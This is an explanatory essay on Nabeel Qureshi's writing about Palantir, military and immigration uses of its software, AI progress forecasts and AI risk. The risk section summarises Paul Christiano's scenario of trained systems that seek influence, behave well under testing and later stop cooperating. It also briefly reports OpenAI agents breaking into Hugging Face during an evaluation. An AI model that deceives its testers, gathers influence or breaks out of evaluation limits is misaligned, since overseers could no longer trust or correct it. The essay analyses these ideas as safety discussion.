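# Nabeel Qureshi on AI progress and its consequences

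## Who is Nabeel Qureshi, and what did he conclude from eight years at Palantir?

Nabeel S. Qureshi is an entrepreneur and essayist who writes about artificial intelligence and spent eight years at Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and large businesses. (The Christian author Nabeel Qureshi, who died in 2017, was a different man.) On his website Qureshi says he grew up in England and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, where he specialised in development economics, Derek Parfit and the later Wittgenstein. He became a founding employee of GoCardless, a London payments company, and its vice president of business development. He joined Palantir in the summer of 2015, spent a year in Toulouse working with Airbus, and later led public health projects with US federal agencies, some of them during the Covid-19 response. He left in 2023, became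 a visiting scholar in AI at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and is now building a startup. He has not said publicly what it does.

His two main texts on AI are from 2024. *Compounding Intelligence* (July), a study for Mercatus, is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The study defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The essay *Reflections on Palantir* (October) is mostly a memoir of the company, but it ends with a forecast about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software and data on their own to carry out multi-step tasks. He has also written an article on moral AI for WIRED, and he shared his views in interviews and posts on X in 2025 and 2026.

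Qureshi's memoir of Palantir is the place to start, because what he saw there shaped much of what he thinks about AI inside organisations and about whether people with moral doubts should work on AI.

### How a custom job became Foundry

When Qureshi joined Palantir, it had about 1,500 employees and divided its engineers into two groups. Forward deployed engineers worked at the customer's site three or four days a week and built software for the problem they found there. Product engineers stayed at Palantir's offices and rarely met customers. Qureshi held the title of forward deployed engineer, as did nearly everyone else outside the product team.

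Airbus was Qureshi's first real customer. He moved to Toulouse and spent four days a week in the factory. Airbus's chief executive had told Palantir that his biggest problem was increasing production of the A350, a long-haul airliner. So the engineers combined separate records of work orders, missing parts and quality defects in one interface. Assembly-line workers could use it to mark work as finished, check the schedule, see where parts were and what other teams were doing, and search past defects to learn how others had dealt with them. Qureshi compares it to Asana, an office task-tracking app, "but for building planes". He says it helped Airbus quadruple the pace of A350 production while maintaining its quality standards. But Qureshi helped build the software, and his essay doesn't separate its effect from that of anything else Airbus did to speed up production.

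A team of four or five on site had to show the customer something that worked within a week or two, so they wrote code quickly, took shortcuts that would cause trouble later, and didn't try to make the program reusable. Product engineers did the generalising by watching for chores that their colleagues kept doing by hand at site after site and building tools to do them. Magritte pulled in data from the customer's existing systems, Contour let people make charts by pointing and clicking, and Workshop let them build small web applications. These tools eventually became Foundry, a platform that Palantir opened directly to customers, which people inside the company considered radical because the tools were still so rough. By 2024 Foundry accounted for more than half of revenue. Qureshi does not say which parts of the Airbus software ended up in Foundry, so the Airbus story illustrates the on-site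 work better than the generalising.

A company that orders software normally writes a list of requirements, but Qureshi thinks the list leaves out most of what matters, such as how people on the floor really do the work and who has to agree before anything changes. Palantir's engineers travelled so much because they could learn this by sitting beside those people. They also learned the office politics, which Qureshi regards as the main obstacle to getting anything done. New recruits received a copy of *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre, partly because it explains how people signal high and low status, and an engineer who could not read people was unlikely to get access to the customer's data. Qureshi saw the core of the business as data integration, the work of getting access to scattered data, cleaning it and putting it where people can use it.

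For years outsiders dismissed Palantir as a consultancy that called itself a software company, or a "sparkling Accenture", as the page for Qureshi's 2025 podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *How Palantir built the ultimate founder factory*, puts it. Qureshi grants that this was close to the truth in 2016 but argues that it was wrong by 2024. His evidence is Palantir's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering what it sold. It was 80% in 2023, compared with 32% at Accenture, which is a consultancy. A firm that has to send out more people for each new sale cannot normally reach a margin of 80%.

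This is a fairly persuasive description of Palantir in 2023, but weaker evidence of a change, because the essay gives no 2016 margin for comparison. Gross margin also depends on accounting choices. Engineers' time lowers it if the firm counts that time as a cost of delivery, but not if the firm counts it as a cost of winning customers. Qureshi discloses that he owned Palantir stock when he wrote the essay and that his new startup would do some work with government. Palantir was then worth about $97 billion.

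He admires the founders but doesn't idealize the culture, which he calls closer to a messianic cult than to a normal software company. He says Palantir paid below the market rate and often seemed to have no strategy. But it tolerated argument. A colleague showed him an email thread in which an entry-level engineer fought openly with a director, with around a thousand people copied in. He thinks the company's bad reputation helped it recruit, because it attracted people who had always wanted to do defence work and put off those who cared too much about hostile news stories. He does not discuss the risk that employees selected for ignoring bad press may be slow to notice when it is accurate.

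### The argument for grey areas

In discussing whether people should have worked at Palantir, Qureshi sorts its work into three moral categories. Ordinary corporate work, for firms like FedEx or CVS, is neutral. Some work is plainly good, such as helping the Centers for Disease Control with a pandemic or helping investigators find child abusers. He calls the rest grey areas: work for armies, spy agencies, police, immigration enforcement, oil companies and health insurers. These institutions constantly face morally difficult decisions and get some of them wrong.

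Qureshi argues that refusing all work in grey areas is "an abdication of responsibility". Critics, as he describes them, want engineers to avoid such work because it will sometimes serve a bad decision. He answers that somebody must defend the country and enforce the law, and that people who feel uneasy about policing still call the police after a burglary. If every capable engineer refuses, the institutions will carry on without them and do the job worse. He had opposed the Iraq war, but he did not think this obliged him to avoid the military, which also does things he supports. He adds that he spent some of his childhood in a repressive country and would rather not see a world that leans towards China or Russia.

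Qureshi says there is no general answer to which customers a company should accept. He describes Palantir's rule roughly as working with most grey-area institutions unless they are clearly bad, and trusting the democratic process to improve them over time. Following this rule means betting that the work does more good than harm and that "being in the room is better than not". His main evidence for the first bet is that Palantir's software helped stop several terrorist attacks, which he thinks is enough to vindicate the company's stance. He says he cannot give details, so readers have to take this on trust. Even if it is true, showing that the work did more good than harm would also require counting the harms.

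A country's need for police or border officers does not show that it needs them to have much more powerful tools, since a better tool enlarges whatever the institution is already doing. Qureshi acknowledges that the stance can become "a fully general argument for doing whatever the power structure wants", and writes that the only protection is to judge case by case. It therefore matters a good deal whether Palantir ever judged a case and said no, and the essay gives one example of it doing so.

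### Immigration enforcement since 2025

The example is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Qureshi writes that during Donald Trump's first term, Palantir stopped working with Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the ICE division that arrests and deports people, but kept working with Homeland Security Investigations, the division that investigates crimes.

The line did not last. In April 2025, six months after the essay came out, TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported a contract worth almost $30 million. ICE awarded it without competitive bids, and ImmigrationOS identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. The following winter, a Palantir app called ELITE appeared on the phones of deportation officers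 in ERO, the ICE division Palantir had earlier left. The app compiles dossiers on people ICE may want to arrest, maps their locations, and scores how reliable the information is. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, interviewed five ICE officials who said that the app comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. Some of those officers, hired in a rush, had not yet passed their background checks.

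This doesn't make Qureshi's account of the first Trump term false, but it removes the only refusal he could point to. The company could still be defended by the other half of its rule, since voters returned Trump to office and a contractor should not overrule the democratic process. But the rule as Qureshi puts it depends on trusting that process to move institutions "in a good direction", and it gives no guidance to an engineer who thinks the voters have moved one in a bad direction. The ordinary checks that would make such trust reasonable have also been weak. Loftus reports that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. In October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system onto Foundry. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*,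 found no price, schedule or reason for the choice in the official justification.

ICE's choice of Palantir also poses a problem for the case-by-case approach. The International Bar Association's *Palantir and the rule of law* reports that the agency's published reasons included its existing use of the company's software in other areas, which made a new system easier to install. Earlier work that a person could defend on its own merits thus made later work easier for ICE to buy. A company that judges each contract separately will miss this effect on future contracts.

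In a footnote, Qureshi objects to journalists who call Palantir a data-mining firm. He says the customer owns the data and Palantir only joins it together, which still seems accurate. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that ICE was the buyer in a new purchase of personal records. But for a person whose records end up in the system, it makes little difference which of the two owns them.

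### The Minab school strike

The hardest test so far came from the military. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts are somewhat higher. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software that runs on Palantir's platform. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

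The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. What is public comes from officials who talked to reporters. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. A longer version, drawn from a Bloomberg investigation, appears in Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline goes further than the text beneath it, which describes three failures, only one of them to do with AI:

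- US databases still listed the compound as a military site, although walls had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed in 2019 and recorded it in a system that had no link to the main intelligence database.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one, and no such official reviewed the site.
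- Maven helped compress the vetting of targets from hours to minutes, and some personnel expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It did not.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for errors that human reviewers missed.

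The reply may well be contractually correct, but it fits badly with the company Qureshi describes in his essay, where engineers were expected to solve the customer's whole problem and Palantir's main product was cleaning and connecting scattered data. A correction stuck in an unconnected database is the kind of fault he says his colleagues flew around the world to fix.

Minab matters to Qureshi's argument for grey areas because it bears out his own warning about amplifying existing processes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which only copies current military tasks can speed up that type of error. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, says people who hand their critical thinking to software come to depend on it. But humans have also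 made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

Palantir's absence would not have kept such software out of the war either. Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Palantir took on the work. This is probably the best evidence for Qureshi's view that refusal by one firm changes little. There is less support for his bet on being involved. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. As a supplier, Palantir could have proposed a check on stale intelligence before the war, and it evidently knew how to build one, but it did so only after the children were dead.

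### Reception

The essay's early readers mostly took it as a piece about management. The economist Tyler Cowen posted two extracts in *Reflections on Palantir*, on his blog Marginal Revolution. One was on the company's intellectual intensity and the other on Foundry and the 80% margin. He called the rest "interesting throughout" and wanted more people to describe what institutions are like from the inside. Cowen was not a detached reader, since Qureshi thanks him for comments on the draft and quotes him several times.

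Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a software developer, was less enthusiastic. In a short note titled *Reflections on Palantir*, he warned that Qureshi's admiring tone and deference to people like Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir, would put off most of Kaplan-Moss's own readers. But he agreed with much of Qureshi's conclusion about embedding engineers with customers, and said he had seen the same model work at 18F and the US Digital Service, two technology teams inside the federal government. This is a useful correction to Qureshi, who presents the method as something Palantir had and government contractors lacked. If public servants could do it too, a reader can accept the lesson about software without accepting anything he says about armies or deportation.

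Neither man took up the moral argument. The most serious challenge to it came from thirteen former Palantir employees, who published an open letter in May 2025 criticising the company's work for the Trump administration. Their letter was about Palantir, not the essay, and objected that ICE was tracking migrants with software they had helped to develop. Qureshi had allowed for such cases, writing that it is better to be in the room "even if you later have to leave and sound the alarm", as these employees did. Seventeen months after the letter, ICE was still moving systems onto Foundry.

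## Why did he expect AI to keep improving, and where did he think language models would stop?

In *Compounding Intelligence*, Qureshi told a nontechnical audience that AI would probably keep improving at about its recent pace. He thought this could radically change the world by 2030 and catch governments as unprepared as Covid-19 had. He was less sure about LLMs, which he thought might transform the world "but less than the hype implies".

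He gives no date of his own for AGI. He starts from a 2009 prediction by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, that human-level AI would arrive between 2025 and 2028. After that, he thinks LLMs might stall at roughly the human level, because they learn from human writing. Or they might pass it and progress rapidly over 10 or 15 years towards superintelligence, meaning AI that can make research advances people could not. He advises preparing for superhuman AI by the end of the decade, "even if the chances are low".

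### The analogy with Moore's law

Qureshi expects AI to keep improving as computer chips did, with new sources of improvement taking over as old ones run out. He points out that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, outlived the technique that first drove it. Until about 2005, manufacturers kept up mainly by shrinking transistors. When shrinking became harder, many people expected the trend to end, but manufacturers kept it going with larger chips and other changes. The law also gave the industry a target.

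He names data, compute, algorithmic efficiency and various other innovations as the four sources of AI progress. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. The other innovations include the transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs.

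Qureshi needed the trend in AI progress to hold until 2030. The obvious objection is that growth curves flatten, but this was not a reckless bet. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives people who distrust detailed forecasts a rule of thumb, which is to expect a trend they don't understand to last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the trend from 2017, so in 2024 the rule would have put its likely end around 2031.

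A bigger weakness is that Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, while intelligence has no agreed unit. More compute improves a model's predictions of text in a regular way, but it is harder to foresee what the model will then be able to do. Early in the study, Qureshi writes that developers can forecast future abilities with surprising accuracy, but later, when he defends LLMs against their critics, he argues that the models keep showing abilities their developers did not predict.

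### Working through the figures

Qureshi writes that compute capacity doubles every 9 to 10 months, and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. He doesn't multiply the two rates together, but it is easy to do. Taking 9.5 months for the first, the gain over a year is:

2^(12/9.5) × 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.4 × 2.8 ≈ 6.8

So a developer's effective compute on this trend grows nearly sevenfold each year, counting better methods as if they were extra chips. From July 2024 to the end of 2029, it grows by a factor of about 40,000.

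Both rates come from real research, but Qureshi misdescribes the compute figure by presenting it as chip capacity growing under Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much compute developers had used to train well-known AI systems. The doubling time of 9.9 months describes just 16 very large models from late 2015 to 2022, and it reflects how much compute companies chose to use on their biggest projects. Training compute grew in line with Moore's law only before 2010, when it doubled about every 21 months.

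If chip performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 1.7 has to come from using more chips or running them longer. Much of his curve therefore depends on budgets, which can stop growing even if engineers keep making progress.

The eight-month figure matches *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), but Qureshi's footnote credits *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). That paper cites an estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work consists of running finished models. Qureshi makes a similar point just before the eight-month figure and cites Ho and colleagues for it, so the two footnotes were probably swapped.

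Ho and colleagues used about 230 language models and fitted versions of this formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. To represent better algorithms, they let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage every year, even when the actual values stayed the same. Their central estimate was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. Across that interval, the yearly gain in the worked example ranges from about 4 to about 13, and the total by the end of 2029 ranges from about 3,000 to more than a million.

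The formula assumes smooth growth, so a good fit is weak evidence that growth was smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that it wasn't. The switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute). Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. This pattern of two large steps with small refinements in between differs from the constant stream of improvements in the Moore's law analogy.

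The same research found that algorithmic gains were much smaller at small scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might save 10% in a small training run and make a very large one four times as efficient. A small cluster would therefore miss some of the gains that the average includes, which bears on Qureshi's prediction that a graduate student will eventually be able to train human-level AI on an ordinary university cluster.

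Even so, recent evidence supports that prediction more than one might expect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A hundred top AI chips, each managing perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 80 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the number of operations required really did halve every eight months, four years of progress would cut that time to about 15 months.

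Qureshi called compute the most important factor, and Ho and colleagues reached the same conclusion for 2012 to 2023. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

### The price of a Manhattan Project

Qureshi puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $10 million and GPT-4 at $100 million, and thinks future runs could plausibly cost anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion. He makes his largest numerical error when he compares these costs to the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. He says a training run on the same scale would cost about $1.3 trillion, but US GDP in 2024 was about $29 trillion, and 0.4% of that is about $115 billion, so his figure is more than ten times too high.

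The mistake has little effect on the forecast, because at a sevenfold gain each year, a factor of eleven amounts to about 15 months. It also made his case sound more extravagant than it was, since his list already included a $100 billion run, which alone would have been close to the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. He added that better algorithms might mean companies never have to spend trillions on a single run. Given what Kaplan has published, that caveat has held up better than the comparison.

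### Running out of text

Qureshi thought data was the input most likely to run short. He put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, about 10 million times the complete works of Shakespeare, and wrote that AI companies would probably exhaust it between 2023 and 2027. Audio, private documents and other untapped sources might supply 10 or even 100 times more. But he cited unattributed "rough estimates" that true human-level AI would need 100,000 to 1 million times more.

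He says developers trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. At about 0.8 words per token, that is over 10 trillion words, more than he estimated for the entire stock of text. Either they used some of the text several times or the stock was larger than he thought.

It was probably larger. He cites the June 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) for the exhaustion date, but that version gives a later window, 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. It estimates the usable stock at around 400 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use, or about 30 times what GPT-4 used. Villalobos and colleagues expected training a model on all of it to take about 5 × 10^28 operations, at least 500 times more than most of the 2026 Claude models took. Developers often train smaller models on extra text, which brings the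 limit closer, but the limit has not yet stopped progress.

Of the ways around this limit, Qureshi was most interested in synthetic data, meaning training material that machines generate. His example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. This method suits chess because the rules determine who has won. Ordinary prose has no comparable test, and Qureshi says that synthetic text is useful only if it is interesting and "in some sense true". He concluded that synthetic data alone was unlikely to produce superhuman AGI beyond the GPT-5 generation.

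He was right to look for a referee. Mathematics and programming have one, because software can check a proof or run a program, and LLMs have since improved greatly in both. The requirement for 100,000 times more data looks wrong, at least for superhuman work in mathematics. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text, only about 240 times GPT-4's training set, so no developer could have met that requirement with human writing.

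### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, often said that LLMs were less intelligent than a house cat. Qureshi takes this claim seriously and divides the case for it into two objections.

One argument for a limit on language models is that text leaves out much of what children and cats learn by seeing and handling things. An LLM might describe a kitchen well and still be unable to walk into an unfamiliar one and make coffee. Qureshi cites as evidence a test in which Meta asked AI models about physical spaces. Although the models could process images, their answers about which room was behind them were no better than random guesses.

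LeCun's other objection is that people can grasp a new concept from a few examples, while LLMs need a great many. Early models could multiply two-digit numbers but failed at three digits, which suggests that they had not learned what multiplication is. Developers can fix any particular failure by training on more examples of it, but that doesn't show what a model will do when nothing in its training data applies.

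Qureshi first replies that people who say what LLMs will never do have a poor record. He writes that GPT-4 could play chess at least as well as 90% of rated players, including in positions that were new to it, so it must be reasoning in some form. He also argues that a wrong answer proves little, because a slightly different prompt often produces the right one. Many of the embarrassing failures involve spelling. LLMs read text in chunks rather than letters, so a question about repeated letters in the names of prime ministers tests how the software divides up words more than it tests intelligence.

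The chess example is the best of these, because memory alone can't explain good play in new positions. The point about prompts is true, but a defender can use it to explain away almost any failure. LeCun wasn't sceptical about AI as a whole, and expected it to surpass human intelligence, probably in more than 10 years and maybe within 20. He has since left Meta and still favours a different design. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes that design as a system that predicts compressed, abstract versions of what it perceives, whereas an LLM predicts the next word.

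### Strong memory, weak reasoning

Qureshi defends LLMs but concedes a good deal to LeCun. Using a distinction from psychology, he says LLMs had plenty of crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge, but little fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that its designer kept out of training data.

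Qureshi attributed the limits of LLMs partly to their lack of search. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made a move so odd that commentators took it for a mistake. It found the move by calculating what would follow from it. LLMs produced one token after another without comparing alternatives, so they were good at answers that only had to look plausible but unreliable when an answer had to be exactly right. Qureshi expected AGI to combine an LLM with other components, and he thought much of AI's value would come from specialised systems for work such as designing molecules. He also predicted that even the LLMs of the end of the decade would not make leaps like Einstein's.

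LLMs soon gained the missing ability. In September 2024, two months after the study came out, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model can try one approach, notice an error and start again. Qureshi had correctly identified what LLMs lacked, but he was wrong to think that writing one token at a time prevented them from gaining it, since reasoning models still write that way.

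The effect shows up in measures of overall progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its general index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change around April 2024. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated progress. The estimate from Ho and colleagues could not have revealed the acceleration, because it leaves out techniques that developers apply after the first stage of training.

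### Proofs, and the Einstein test

The results of autumn 2026 are a much harder test of Qureshi's limits. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

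The same month, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic. Anthropic published the algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in order to show that many other problems were hard.

The description of LLMs as strong on stored knowledge and weak on new problems no longer holds, at least in mathematics. The models could not have retrieved these answers from their training data, because no one had found them before. Qureshi also doubted whether LLMs could be correct as well as plausible. Here the model supplies the ideas and proof-checking software guarantees the result, a combination that looks rather like the system of several parts he expected.

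The prediction about Einstein still holds in a narrow form. Qureshi asked whether an LLM with Einstein's data could come up with general relativity unprompted. Einstein had to decide that the existing account of gravity needed replacing and work out a replacement. Human researchers had already stated the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis precisely, so proving or refuting them shows great originality in method but less in choosing what to ask. The decade also has three years left. None of this affects LeCun's argument about physical experience, because mathematicians can write everything relevant to a proof as text, but Meta's 2024 test is now too old to support that argument.

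### The biggest unknown

Qureshi called AI's contribution to its own development the biggest unknown in his forecast. In 2024 AI models were already helping programmers write code and rating other models' answers, but he had no good estimate of the effect. He expected data centres and energy supply to slow progress even if the software improved rapidly.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

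METR gave AI 80% of the credit, but Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), gives it less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much research labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. His argument is close to Qureshi's view that physical inputs would hold AI research back, except that Anthropic seems to have been able to buy more of them.

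A pseudonymous blogger offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025, so it may be the same one-off change arriving later. If so, Anthropic's progress should continue at a faster but steady rate, whereas it should keep accelerating if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development.

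## What did he say about AI's dangers and about slowing it down?

In the last part of *Compounding Intelligence*, Qureshi mostly argues against acting early on AI's dangers. He thought AI's benefits were already visible and its harms largely speculative, so heavy regulation in 2024 would fail a cost-benefit test. Only one danger, that AI might speed up its own development, persuaded him that governments should do some monitoring.

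He divides AI's dangers into existential risks and misuse. Existential risks threaten humanity as a whole, for example if a powerful AI escapes human control. Misuse means people using AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or propaganda. He wants policy on both to be based on empirical evidence and rigorous models, and in 2024 he found little of either.

Qureshi points out that the inventors of the printing press and the spinning jenny could not have foreseen what followed. He calls people who worry about existential risk overconfident in their forecasts, since "the truth is that nobody knows". That uncertainty is as good a reason to distrust a reassuring story as a detailed story of doom.

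### Christiano's scenario

Qureshi complains that few people who worry about existential risk agree on a concrete threat. His example is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Qureshi reduces the scenario in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) to four steps: companies deploy AI systems throughout the economy, the systems optimise for goals, people become worse at judging whether the systems have met those goals, and eventually machines run society and people can no longer change its course. Qureshi says this "boils down to fear of change", and asks why people would fail to adjust when they have always adjusted before.

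The four steps fairly outline the first half of Christiano's essay, but they omit its reason for expecting trouble, which is that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell whether they are preventing crime. Developers train AI by trial and error, which works best on goals that are easy to measure. So powerful AI might become extremely good at reducing reported crime, partly by suppressing complaints, without making anyone safer. Qureshi makes a similar point about tests of AI models. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, to explain why some models do better on tests than in use. Christiano worries about roughly the same thing happening to companies, police forces and legislatures.

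On the question about adjusting, Christiano expects people to notice and repair bad measures for a while, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow. He thinks some countries may then slow AI development, but they will fall behind economically and militarily. Qureshi's other reply is that many AI systems will only make recommendations, with a human making the final decision. This helps only if the human can judge the recommendation, and an officer with minutes to vet a target, as in the Iran campaign, may not be able to.

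The study leaves out the second half of Christiano's essay, where he argues that training searches through a huge number of possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well too, because doing what developers reward is a good way to gain influence. Testing might not expose it, since its best strategy would be to appear well behaved. Such systems could be useful for years. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, society might reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed at once, and the systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and it is not carried out.

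Qureshi writes that Christiano "is not concerned about killer robots or malicious machine takeovers". This is wrong about the second half of Christiano's essay. In the comments under the essay, Christiano agrees that robot armies are an important aspect of that half and says it "really is more like Terminator". The mistake is easy to make because the essay opens by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. A Vox article misread the essay in a similar way, and Christiano conceded that the word "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea.

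Qureshi's demand for evidence is still partly justified. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and in the comments he says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. One commenter objects that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police each other. Another replies that the systems might still gain more by seizing resources than by following the rules, but nobody in the thread has data that could settle the disagreement.

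But "fear of change" describes motives and doesn't answer an argument about what training selects for. One kind of test Qureshi describes would help researchers investigate that argument, because it checks whether a model deceives people or shows goals of its own.

Waiting for evidence is also risky. Christiano suggests that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a large one happens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Qureshi did not have this kind of evidence in 2024.

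### Can a chatbot help plan a biological attack?

On misuse, Qureshi wrote that existing LLMs did not meaningfully raise the odds of a biological attack, because the relevant information was already on the internet. He thought attackers lacked expertise and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to write down. He cited an experiment reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which RAND, an American research institute, published that January.

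Mouton and colleagues had teams of researchers play attackers without government backing, and each team planned a biological attack in a realistic scenario. Some teams could use an LLM and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

They also warned that the method was sensitive to differences between participants, and said future tests should include more researchers and models. A small and noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, so its result does not justify Qureshi's phrase "it has become clear". The exercise also ended with a written plan, so it could not test his claim about tacit knowledge.

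In a later laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with LLMs or with the internet alone on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the LLM group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. Qureshi's point about practical skill held up fairly well for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

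AI developers had become more cautious by then. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

RAND has since studied AI agents. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Barkan, Dev and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents can choose and operate specialised biological tools themselves. They consider this ability a potential entry point to a wide range of risks. The 2024 exercise could not have measured it because its LLMs only advised human planners. An agent that can run expert software might replace some of the expertise that Qureshi saw as the bottleneck, although somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

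### What he would regulate

Qureshi compares AI to spreadsheets. Criminals use them too, but a reasonable society keeps them legal and protects its institutions against crime. He therefore puts most weight on societal resilience, which means protecting systems such as power, water, food supply and hospitals so that misuse does less harm. Protecting these systems is sensible whatever one thinks of AI, but the comparison is imperfect because AI could help someone find a weakness in the power grid in a way that a spreadsheet does not.

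His positions on particular measures in 2024 were these:

| Measure | His view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
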